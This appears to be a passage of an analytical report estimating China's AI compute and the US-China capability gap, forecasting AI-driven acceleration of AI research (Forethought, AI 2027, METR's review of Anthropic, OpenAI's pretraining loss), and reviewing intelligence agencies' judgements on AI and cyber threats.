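Manufacturing time limits what Huawei can do at short notice. Tom's Hardware cited a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a wafer into finished Ascend chips, so wafers started after April are too late for that year. *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* (Peddie, 2026) reported that in September 2026 Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters, but admitted that supply could not keep up.

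### The Commerce Department's 200,000

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, who oversaw export controls at the US Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei would have the capacity to make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. TahawulTech reported that he also warned against taking comfort in the figure, because China was investing heavily to increase production.

Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei produced 805,000 chips in 2025 and called the official number "significantly off the mark". Epoch AI later estimated 800,000. If these estimates are right, Huawei produced four times the capacity Kessler had described.

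Much of the difference probably depends on whether parts made abroad are counted. TSMC had made about 2.9 million Ascend dies for Huawei, which ordered them through another company to get round the export controls. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) estimated that they were equivalent to about 1 million H100s, which is more computing power than Epoch AI expects from all of Huawei's 2026 production. A teardown of the 910C found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. In a letter to the Commerce Department, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) described the 200,000 figure as the number Huawei could "indigenously manufacture". If the figure covered only domestic production, the department may have been right, but the number was a poor guide to how many chips Huawei could sell.

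The foreign dies cannot explain the whole difference, though. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million of an older model. Either the Commerce Department expected SMIC to make far fewer, or it also left out chips with foreign memory.

The independent estimates also got mixed up as they circulated. McGuire wrote that SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Patel and colleagues' article, expected Huawei to finish 200,000 to 300,000 chips in 2025. But the article gives 805,000 for 2025 and 250,000 to 300,000 for 2026. McGuire therefore treated 800,000 as an aggressive assumption, double the highest public estimate, although SemiAnalysis had published nearly the same figure.

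This hardly affected McGuire's comparison with Nvidia. McGuire calculated that even if Huawei made 2 million chips in 2026, it would produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI's estimate is just under 4%, because Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia and each is rated at about a seventh of the computing power.

### Imports, smuggling and rented chips

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that all the AI chips Chinese companies can use, including chips from abroad, add up to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. That is about 14% of the 20 million sold worldwide by the end of 2025. The estimate covers chips the companies already have or rent, so it is neither a capacity nor a forecast.

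| Source of chips | Median, H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese designs | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

The legal imports include about 1.5 million H20s, which Nvidia designed to comply with the export rules. Together they provide only 224,000 H100-equivalents of arithmetic, but their fast memory makes them very good at running models for users.

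A single news story can change the smuggling estimate a lot. ChinaTalk's median estimate for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 after reports of one alleged scheme to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China. Epoch AI added up the public allegations to get almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but called the total "neither a ceiling nor a floor". Many of the allegations are unproven, and some smuggling has presumably gone unnoticed.

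Rented capacity is the largest and least certain source of compute. US-based cloud companies own about 16 million H100-equivalents and do not publish how much of that Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that they probably use about 670,000 H100-equivalents, and at most about 9 million. The upper bound is too loose to be much use as an estimate, but that uncertainty is an argument for requiring cloud companies to report who their customers are.

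In a second ChinaTalk estimate, *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Corvino worked backwards from what Chinese companies need to train and run their models and got nearly the same total. The two authors compared notes only after they had finished. A ChinaTalk reader also pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing at 1.59 million petaFLOP per second at the end of 2025. If officials were counting 16-bit arithmetic, that is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, close to ChinaTalk's 1.8 million excluding rented chips. Some of this agreement may be luck, since each estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

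### One pooled run

If one developer had all 2.8 million H100-equivalents for 100 days, at the 40% utilisation used for American developers, it could train a model with:

2.8e6 × 1e15 × 0.40 × 8.64e6 s ≈ 9.7e27 FLOP

That is almost 20 times the estimated training compute of Grok 4, the largest known training run. ChinaTalk's range for the number of chips gives 6e27 to 1.7e28 FLOP. Including Huawei's expected 2026 output would raise the median to about 1.3e28 FLOP, but Huawei designed half of those chips to process prompts, and they would be poor at training.

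The estimate of 9.7e27 is generous, even as an upper bound. More than a third of the chips are abroad, where their owners or governments could cut off access. Without those chips, the estimate falls to 6.3e27. Chinese-designed chips alone would allow about 3.1e27, and they are harder to use than their specifications suggest. According to McGuire, DeepSeek, the developer best known for getting good results from few chips, found that a 910C performed 60% as well as an H100. ChinaTalk, however, counted it as 77%. DeepSeek also tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, but it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia chips.

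The chips also have many owners. Epoch AI thought that splitting them among developers, along with a high rate of defects, made large training runs much harder but not impossible. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated that China would have 4.6 million AI chips of all kinds at the end of 2025 and the United States 14.3 million. But CSIS thought that what mattered was whether China could concentrate enough of them. At the end of 2025, OpenAI alone had nearly as many H100-equivalents as ChinaTalk counted inside China. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit* cites an estimate that OpenAI has about as much computing power as China's whole AI industry.

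A rough estimate of what one developer is likely to train is far smaller. Suppose the best-supplied Chinese developer has a tenth of the total, or 280,000 H100-equivalents, and uses half of them to serve customers, as OpenAI did in 2025. If final training runs took the same share of its research compute as Denain and Wu found at Z.ai and MiniMax, they would total 2e26 to 4e26 FLOP over a year, spread across all the models it released. The pooled run is 25 to 45 times larger. The one-tenth share is a guess, but even a developer with twice as many chips would still be far below the pooled figure.

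### DeepSeek and the limits of counting chips

DeepSeek reportedly trained its V3 model with about a tenth of the compute that Meta had used for a comparable model. One reason was a design called mixture of experts, in which only a small part of the model processes each token. Training compute depends on the number of parameters used for each token, so a developer can make the model much larger without a proportional increase in compute.

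DeepSeek trained V3 within any plausible limit on its compute, but the model undermined the assumption that a given level of quality requires a given number of FLOP. If a developer needs only a tenth as much compute as before, a run of 1e27 FLOP can match what would have taken 1e28 with the old methods. An assessor who correctly calculates the largest possible run, but uses last year's models to judge what it could achieve, will set the upper bound on capability too low. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes Chinese researchers who began to innovate out of necessity once they could no longer count on Nvidia chips. Efficiency may not close the gap with the United States, however, because American developers can copy published methods and run them on more chips.

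DeepSeek's success is also a weak test of the export controls. For about a year, Chinese companies could legally buy the H800, which had roughly the same arithmetic speed as the H100, and they bought about 116,000 of them. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concluded that DeepSeek's success partly reflected failures in the early controls.

Distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs, also lets Chinese developers build better models than their own chips would allow. They benefit from compute that an American company has already used, which a count of Chinese chips leaves out. But a developer can only copy what the other model's outputs reveal, and distillation is more useful for catching up than for getting ahead.

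Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot released in July 2026, may be an example. According to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), it beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding, which means writing the parts of a website that users see. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* reported that it ranked third on a broad index of capability, well ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Max and DeepSeek's V4 Pro. On the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot itself published, K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 but Fable 5 on only 12. It came far behind the leading US models when the British and American government testing institutes examined its ability to attack software. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggested distillation as a possible reason. Distillation could explain the gap if the American models had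 refused to write such attacks, leaving little for Moonshot to copy, but uneven results don't prove that it happened.

### The gap in months

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and measures how long Chinese models take to reach a level that US models have already reached. Since 2023 the lag has averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14 months. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested DeepSeek's V4 on nine benchmarks, including two with private questions that developers could not have trained on, and estimated that it was about eight months behind. CAISI judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model (one that anyone can download) at its release, but that it was still behind the US frontier.

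Other comparisons make the gap look smaller. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, but Epoch AI grouped models by release policy, not by country. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reported a Bloomberg Intelligence analysis that found the top Chinese models were 3% behind on the LiveBench benchmark, compared with 15% earlier in the year. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4.

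A 3% gap in test scores and a gap of eight months can both be right, because when the best models answer most of a test's questions correctly, several months of progress may add only a few points. Only three of the top 15 models on LiveBench were Chinese. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the gap could be as much as nine months, with export controls and a crackdown on distillation putting pressure on Chinese developers.

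All of these measures rely on released models, and developers can keep a model private for months. If an American developer held its model back for four months and a Chinese developer for one, a seven-month gap between releases would mean a ten-month gap in what they could build. If the delays were reversed, the gap would be four months. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* describes Chinese developers as having a faster release cycle, which suggests that the real gap is larger than the published one. But outsiders do not know the delays, and a secret Chinese project would not appear in the comparison. Counting chips is useful because the number of chips limits the size of hidden training runs as well as public ones.

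### The argument over export controls

In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, which has more memory bandwidth than the H100 and similar arithmetic speed. McGuire argued against this because, in McGuire's view, China equals or surpasses the United States in data, talent, algorithms and electricity, leaving computing power as the one large American advantage. Selling 3 million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could make in a year until at least 2028. It would also roughly double the computing power that ChinaTalk estimates China has now. When ChinaTalk made that estimate, the regulatory status of H200 orders was still unresolved.

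The production estimates support McGuire's view of how much the controls restrict supply. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million chips in 2026 with enough memory, instead of about 300,000. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output would still be around 1% of Nvidia's in 2028 if it used only Chinese HBM. McGuire also noted that DeepSeek had repeatedly named computing power as its biggest constraint.

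Critics of strict controls doubt that these figures help much in predicting who will build the best AI. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's head, argues that China already has enough computing power and can make up for weak chips by using more of them. ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal* disputes this, and Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips to China. CSIS, which favours compute as the main measure of the competition, nevertheless warned of "legibility theater", in which analysts measure what is easy to count instead of what matters. Brookings published a different objection, that banning sales gives China a stronger incentive to improve its own chips, which could then spread around the world. It proposed letting American companies sell China highly capable chips, though not their best.

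The critics are right that a shortage of chips does not translate directly into worse models. If American training compute grows fivefold a year, a developer seven months behind uses about 2.6 times less compute. Huawei's output is about 25 times smaller than Nvidia's, which would correspond to a two-year delay. Chinese developers are doing much better than that because of efficiency, distillation and the foreign chips they own or rent.

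But developers trained today's models on chips they acquired in earlier years, when Huawei could still use TSMC's dies and its own stockpile of foreign memory. Epoch AI expects that stockpile to run out in 2026. If chips are what limits Chinese developers most, the gap should widen from 2027, unless China gets large numbers of H200s or rents much more capacity abroad.

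## How fast AI could speed up its own development

AI progress depends on both how many chips developers have and how well they use them, and their methods improve every year. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that training compute was growing about 4.5-fold a year, that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given performance about threefold a year, and that improvements made after pre-training added roughly another threefold gain a year. By these estimates, the best models were advancing as if training compute alone were growing about 40-fold a year. On a logarithmic scale, about 60% of that progress came from software.

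Human researchers did almost all the work behind those figures. If AI models take over much of it, better models can do more research, which leads to still better models. More efficient software also lets the same chips run more copies of a model, so a developer can expand its research workforce without hiring people or adding chips. *Three types of intelligence explosion*, by Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, distinguishes this software loop from two slower ones, in which AI designs better chips or helps to make more of them.

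If AI speeds up its own development, past trends could be a poor guide to future progress. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's research effort grows by less than 5% a year, and that AI's total cognitive labour grows more than 500 times as fast. While AI does a small share of the research, even very fast growth in its labour hardly changes the total research effort. Once that share is large, the total can start growing much faster within a year or two, and a trend line fitted to earlier data doesn't show when this will happen.

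### Forethought's model

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has published a model of the software loop. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, starts from the point at which AI can do all of a developer's research. It holds the number of chips fixed and estimates how much AI could improve through better software alone.

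They assume that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster. This speedup is small relative to the number of AI researchers a developer could run, mainly because those researchers would have to share the same chips for their experiments.

What happens next depends on the returns to research effort, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before, but the developer can also run twice as many AI researchers by then. Each doubling therefore takes

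2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is above 1, the doublings come faster and faster until something stops them. If r is below 1, they slow down.

A simplified calculation shows how much depends on r. Suppose software efficiency tripled every year before automation, doubling about every 7.6 months, and automation at first makes progress eight times faster.

| r | Time each doubling takes, compared with the last | Progress in the first year, at the old pace |
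|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2.8 times as long | About 2 years' worth |
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | About 3.6 years' worth |
| 1.0 | The same | 8 years' worth |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times as long | No limit except the efficiency ceiling |

With r at 1.2, the doublings shorten so quickly that an unlimited number would fit into the first nine months. That is impossible, so the model must cap efficiency at that of the best software that could ever run on those chips. Davidson and Houlden estimate that this ceiling is between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the efficiency of the software in use when automation begins. Returns would presumably shrink as software approached the ceiling, but the table doesn't account for this.

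Their own results are less extreme. They estimated about a 60% chance that the loop would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They defined a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from chips and software combined.

The ceiling is the weakest part of the model. Davidson based it partly on interviews about how far software could surpass the efficiency of the human brain. After readers objected, Davidson agreed that the uncertainty was much wider than the simulated range, so very large explosions are more likely than the simulations indicated. The 20% is therefore probably too low, even if the rest of the model is right.

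The model also measures time from the point when AI can do all of the research, which may be near or far away, much as the Rumsfeld Commission counted five years from a decision. Anyone using the model to forecast a date has to estimate separately when AI will reach that point.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

AI research depends on experiments as well as ideas. A developer that added a million AI researchers but no chips could think of far more experiments than it could run. If experiments are the main limit on progress, the extra researchers would mostly wait for chips, and the feedback loop of AI speeding up its own development would stall.

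Economists often describe this kind of problem with a formula that allows one input to replace another only partly. If thinking and experiments matter equally at the start, and the amount of thinking grows by a factor L while compute stays fixed, then:

speed-up = (½ × L^ρ + ½)^(1/ρ)

Here ρ measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. When ρ is negative, even unlimited thinking cannot raise the speed-up above 2^(−1/ρ). This limit is a factor of 2 when ρ is −1, 4 when it is −0.5, and 32 when it is −0.2. Two people who disagree modestly about ρ can therefore disagree about whether to expect a mild acceleration or an explosion. Measuring ρ well would require a developer to have a hundred times more research labour with the same chips, and no developer has had that yet.

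Software engineering offers some weaker evidence. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argued that this implied coding agents had more than doubled what individual researchers could do, although overall progress would speed up by less because it also depends on compute. A reader replied that engineers might be testing more ideas without finding good ones any more often. If coding had taken half their time and each piece of useful code still needed the same amount of other work, useful code could at most have doubled. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, either useful code now needs less of that other work or much of the extra code has little value.

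Defenders of the fast view reply that better software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments. AI researchers might also choose better experiments. A developer that needed half as many chip-hours per finding could produce as many findings as if it had twice as many chips for experiments. But small experiments do not always predict what will work in a full-size training run, and the computing power used in those large runs is the hardest to reduce.

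OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that the median OpenAI researcher would give up 30% of their team's compute to keep the best coding agents for three months or, in a separate question, 40% of its headcount. This suggests that compute is not a strict bottleneck, because if it were, nobody would trade it for coding help. But the trade was hypothetical, and the agents themselves run on chips. The median researcher used $2,400 of agent work a day at list prices in October 2026, so compute also limits the supply of AI agents to do research.

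### AI 2027

The best-known fast scenario is *AI 2027*, which a group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company whose models increasingly do its research. In early 2026 the models make the company's algorithmic progress 50% faster than it would be without AI, and by January 2027 they make it three times as fast. In March the company has AI coders better than any human, but progress is only four times as fast because research involves more than writing code. By September the company has 300,000 copies of a superhuman AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Around the end of the year it reaches superintelligence, which is AI far better than the best people at every intellectual task.

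In the scenario, those copies supply as much thinking in September as 15 million people, but they speed up algorithmic progress only about 50-fold because the company lacks the compute for enough experiments. The scenario is fast because it rests on the judgment that even a severe bottleneck would leave room for a very large gain.

AI 2027 gave 2027 as the most likely single year, but its authors' median dates were later. Both can be true. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, every other year a smaller chance, and the years after 2028 a combined 55%. The most likely year is then 2027, but the forecaster thinks the event will probably happen after 2028. Readers who read the title as a forecast would have expected superintelligence earlier than the authors did, much as readers of the 1999 missile estimate could mistake "could" for "will".

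Later forecasts differ widely. According to METR's *Notes*, Kwa published a simpler model in February 2026, based on one from the same group, in which AI does 99% of AI research in about 2032. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google contradict the fast forecasts. From June to October 2026, the length of task that models could complete 80% of the time in OpenAI's real research grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's time horizons would predict. Naam attributed the gap to benchmarks, which tend to use well-defined tasks that a computer can mark.

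OpenAI's figures still show rapid improvement. Its agents' estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates varied widely by type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models. A company can automate much routine research at those rates, but it still needs people to check the results and to do what the agents can't. The later stages of the scenario also require new ideas about how to train models, and coming up with those may be much harder than completing set tasks.

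### METR at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI has begun to speed up its own development comes from Anthropic's internal records. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR examined the company's data on training, compute, benchmarks and staff, and held about 15 interviews. METR concluded in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

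The public part of the case relies on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. METR estimated that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic had previously published a figure of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reported that METR's figure was higher because it included models Anthropic had not yet released. METR had data on three recent ones, which finished training between July and October, so outsiders looking only at public models would have seen a weaker acceleration.

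The estimate depends on how analysts draw the trend line. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026), posted on LessWrong, redrew the chart and found that a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before, also matched the data well, which would mean some of the doubling was a one-off gain.

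METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, but that other causes had probably played a large role in late 2025. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would have been 1.2 times the old rate, so AI would have multiplied Anthropic's progress by about 1.7.

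The causes are harder to establish than the pace. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found an earlier speed-up on three of four measures. It seemed to come from reasoning models, a new kind of model developed by human researchers, so an acceleration can happen without AI doing the research. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that its newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR treated the answers as very weak evidence. If the estimates were even roughly right, most of the gain in individual productivity did not carry over to the company as a whole, as the bottleneck argument would imply.

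Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs about AI, wrote in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's result put progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the scenario's multiplier covers only algorithmic progress, while METR's covers all progress, including progress from more chips. If 60% of progress comes from software and chips kept contributing at the old rate, METR's estimates imply that AI had roughly doubled the pace of software progress by October. The scenario's multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026 and 3 in January 2027, so Anthropic was about on schedule. Being on schedule does not make the scenario's later stages likely, since they require AI to do research without people, and METR was told that AI had so far mainly assisted people.

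METR also saw no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, training compute, experiments or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It was not confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

On 22 November 2026 OpenAI published a different measure, the pretraining loss of its models. This loss, also called log-perplexity, measures how badly a model predicts the next token on average. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gave the loss of its models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of the company's own code that it had kept out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. At about 0.76, an internal model began to solve open problems in mathematics.

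*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 of the models. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast.

The ratio is large partly because the earlier rate was low. A decline of 0.022 a year adds up to less than 0.1 between 2022 and early 2026, and the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 alone was 0.08. Mowshowitz pointed out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that on this measure GPT-5.2 was barely better than GPT-4, a model nearly three years older. OpenAI's models improved greatly in those years, but mainly through post-training and reasoning, which this measure does not capture.

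Another LessWrong user, gw (2026), argued in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI was catching up. In gw's account, OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of accumulated human research and used the chips it had gained in the meantime. OpenAI similarly attributed most of the acceleration to long-term investments in research and compute, and a smaller part to automation, though it said AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models. The sevenfold figure is therefore poor evidence that AI is speeding up AI research, because a company recovering from a slump would show much the same acceleration.

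Whatever caused the change, the record still matters for forecasting because OpenAI expects further transformative capabilities once the loss reaches 0.68 to 0.70. Starting from 0.76, that would take four and a half to six months at the new rate, but about three years at the old one. If the recent drop came from a backlog of ideas and unused chips, the rate should slow when they run out. Pachocki thought it might rise instead, and wrote that AI "could conceivably" bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", but OpenAI gave no probability for this.

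### A threshold for expected speed

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safety precautions to what its models can do, includes a threshold for dramatic acceleration of AI progress. The threshold applies if Anthropic either observes the acceleration or expects it. Data can confirm or refute an observation, but a developer might need several months of it to be sure, and waiting that long would be risky if progress is speeding up. Acting on an expectation allows the company to prepare before the acceleration shows up in its results.

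Anthropic's public statements have changed quickly. METR found that Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic described the speed-up from AI as significant, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reported that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

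This kind of evidence can't reliably distinguish 1.97 from 2. But a reader told "not yet" would think the company was clearly below 2, when its own best estimate was almost 2. METR said the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might plausibly have crossed the early warning threshold already.

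METR published both documents on 5 November. Ajeya Cotra, also at METR, read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Five days later, in an amended filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

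Outsiders can check little of this. They can see METR's conclusions, the index scores and a table describing the kinds of evidence it examined. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not public, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided compute between safety and capabilities before METR reached a conclusion. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, but wrote that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal.

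Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). McCandlish said that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would reveal commercial secrets and help other developers go faster, which would increase the risks METR was worried about. This is a serious reason to withhold the methods, but a weaker one to withhold a forecast of the company's overall pace, because a forecast would give rivals much less to copy.

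The redactions matter most for the claim in Anthropic's filing. Outsiders can compare the observed speed-up with the scores of models the company has released, but they cannot check the expected speed-up this way because METR could not publish the Anthropic forecasts it saw for a future model.

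## What intelligence agencies have said about frontier AI

Outsiders cannot check what Anthropic expects of its next models, but some government agencies see models before the public does and collect secret information about people who might misuse them. Three public documents give some idea of what these agencies have concluded. *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* is a May 2025 forecast by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) included a short section on AI in its annual threat assessment, published in March. *The AI shift in cyber risk* (2026) is a warning to business leaders from the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence-sharing alliance of Australia, Britain, Canada, New Zealand and the United States.

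The table classifies the agencies' main judgements as upper-bound, likely or unclear. A judgement is unclear if it could be either of the first two, or if it lacks something an estimate needs, such as a date.

| Source | Judgement | Subject | Probability term | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NCSC | AI makes parts of cyber intrusions more effective, and attacks become more frequent and intense | Attackers | Almost certain | Likely |
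| NCSC | More states and criminals get AI tools for intrusion | Attackers | Highly likely | Likely |
| NCSC | Critical systems become more vulnerable by 2027 if defences lag | Attackers and defenders | Realistic possibility | Likely, with a condition |
| NCSC | Only highly capable states can use AI to the full in advanced operations | Attackers | None | Upper-bound |
| NCSC | Fully automated advanced attacks by 2027 | Attackers | Unlikely | Unclear |
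| U.S. Intelligence Community | China aims to replace the United States as AI leader by 2030 | States | None | Unclear |
| U.S. Intelligence Community | AI has the potential to help design weapons and influence cyber operations | The technology | None | Unclear |
| Five Eyes cyber security agencies | Frontier models exceed expectations and transform cyber attack and defence within months | Models | None | Unclear |

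### Attackers to 2027

The NCSC attached a likelihood term from the official British scale to most of its judgements, so readers can convert them into rough odds. It drew on classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and open sources, but did not explain which evidence supported which judgement. It focused mainly on attackers and mentioned developers' choices only briefly, warning, without giving odds, that developers might put speed ahead of security in the rush to release a leading model.

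Several of the judgements it called almost certain would have been hard to get wrong. It judged that AI would almost certainly continue to make parts of an intrusion more effective, but did not estimate by how much. It was also almost certain that insufficient security would give attackers more opportunities, which is nearly true by definition. It called technical surprise "likely", which on the British scale means a chance of about 55% to 75%, but expecting surprise is compatible with being 95% sure of forecasts this broad.

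The NCSC's judgement about critical systems is more useful. The agency thought there was a slightly less than even chance that these systems would become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027 if defences lagged or stayed the same. The overall odds also depend on how likely defences were to lag. The agency was almost certain that a large proportion of systems would fall behind, but it did not estimate how many of those would be critical.

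The agency's closest statement to an upper bound was that, in the near term, only highly capable states could make full use of AI in advanced operations. It named money, good training data and expertise as the constraints. Most other attackers would have to use or adapt commercial and open models. That limits them only if commercial models are much weaker than what a state could build for itself. By June 2026, it was doubtful that commercial models were that much weaker. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* reported that the US government had barred foreign nationals from using two of Anthropic's commercial models, Mythos and Fable, on national security grounds. For an attacker without a state's resources, the main constraint may now be access to such a model.

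The judgement on automation is the hardest to classify. The NCSC wrote that "the development of fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" was unlikely in the period to 2027. This could mean that the technology would not be good enough, or that attackers would not bother to build such a system while skilled people could do the work. The next sentence, that skilled attackers would need to remain in the loop, suggests that the agency meant the technology. That sentence has no probability term, so it is much firmer than the one before it, in which "unlikely" implies a 25% to 35% chance.

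### States in March 2026

The U.S. Intelligence Community treated AI mainly as a contest between countries. It named no developer and used no probability terms in the AI section of its assessment. It called China the most capable competitor and wrote that China aimed to displace the United States as the global AI leader by 2030. The previous year's assessment, quoted in Dawn's *China poses top military cyber threat to US*, had said China "almost certainly" had a strategy to do this. The claim looks firmer without "almost certainly", but both passages describe China's aim and don't estimate its chance of success.

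The same agencies were more precise about weapons. Besides the conditional estimate of an Iranian ICBM by 2035, they projected that the number of missiles threatening the United States would grow from more than 3,000 to more than 16,000 by then. On Taiwan they came close to a two-tier assessment, judging that China's military was probably making steady but uneven progress on the capabilities it would use to seize the island, and that Chinese leaders did not currently plan to invade in 2027. The AI section has no similar assessment of how large a model a Chinese developer could train, or probably would train.

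The cyber threats section of the U.S. Intelligence Community's public assessment does not mention AI, although the AI section briefly mentions cyber operations. The Intelligence Community intended the assessment to cover mainly the next year. Yet three months later the National Security Agency (NSA), a member of that community, signed a warning that AI would transform cyber attack and defence within months. The agencies may have learned a lot that spring, or they may have left something they already expected out of the public assessment.

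### "Not years, it is months"

In the statement of 22 June, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies wrote that frontier models "are anticipated to exceed current industry expectations" and would fundamentally transform attack and defence. They added, "The timeline is not years, it is months."

The agencies did not say who anticipated this, what the industry expected or how many months they meant. The months could be the time until better models exist, until attackers use them or until companies have to change their defences. Later in the statement, the agencies used almost the same phrase for a different claim, that assumptions about cyber risk can become outdated in "months, not years".

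In their June statement, the Five Eyes cyber security agencies cited no evidence, named no model or company and gave no odds. The NCSC had said in its 2025 forecast that it used the British scale for every assessment, judgement or prediction. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, signed the June statement, which does not use the scale. This may be because the statement was an appeal to company boards, not an intelligence assessment. Its advice, such as installing security updates faster and replacing old systems, would be sensible under almost any forecast, and the agencies noted that these actions were not new.

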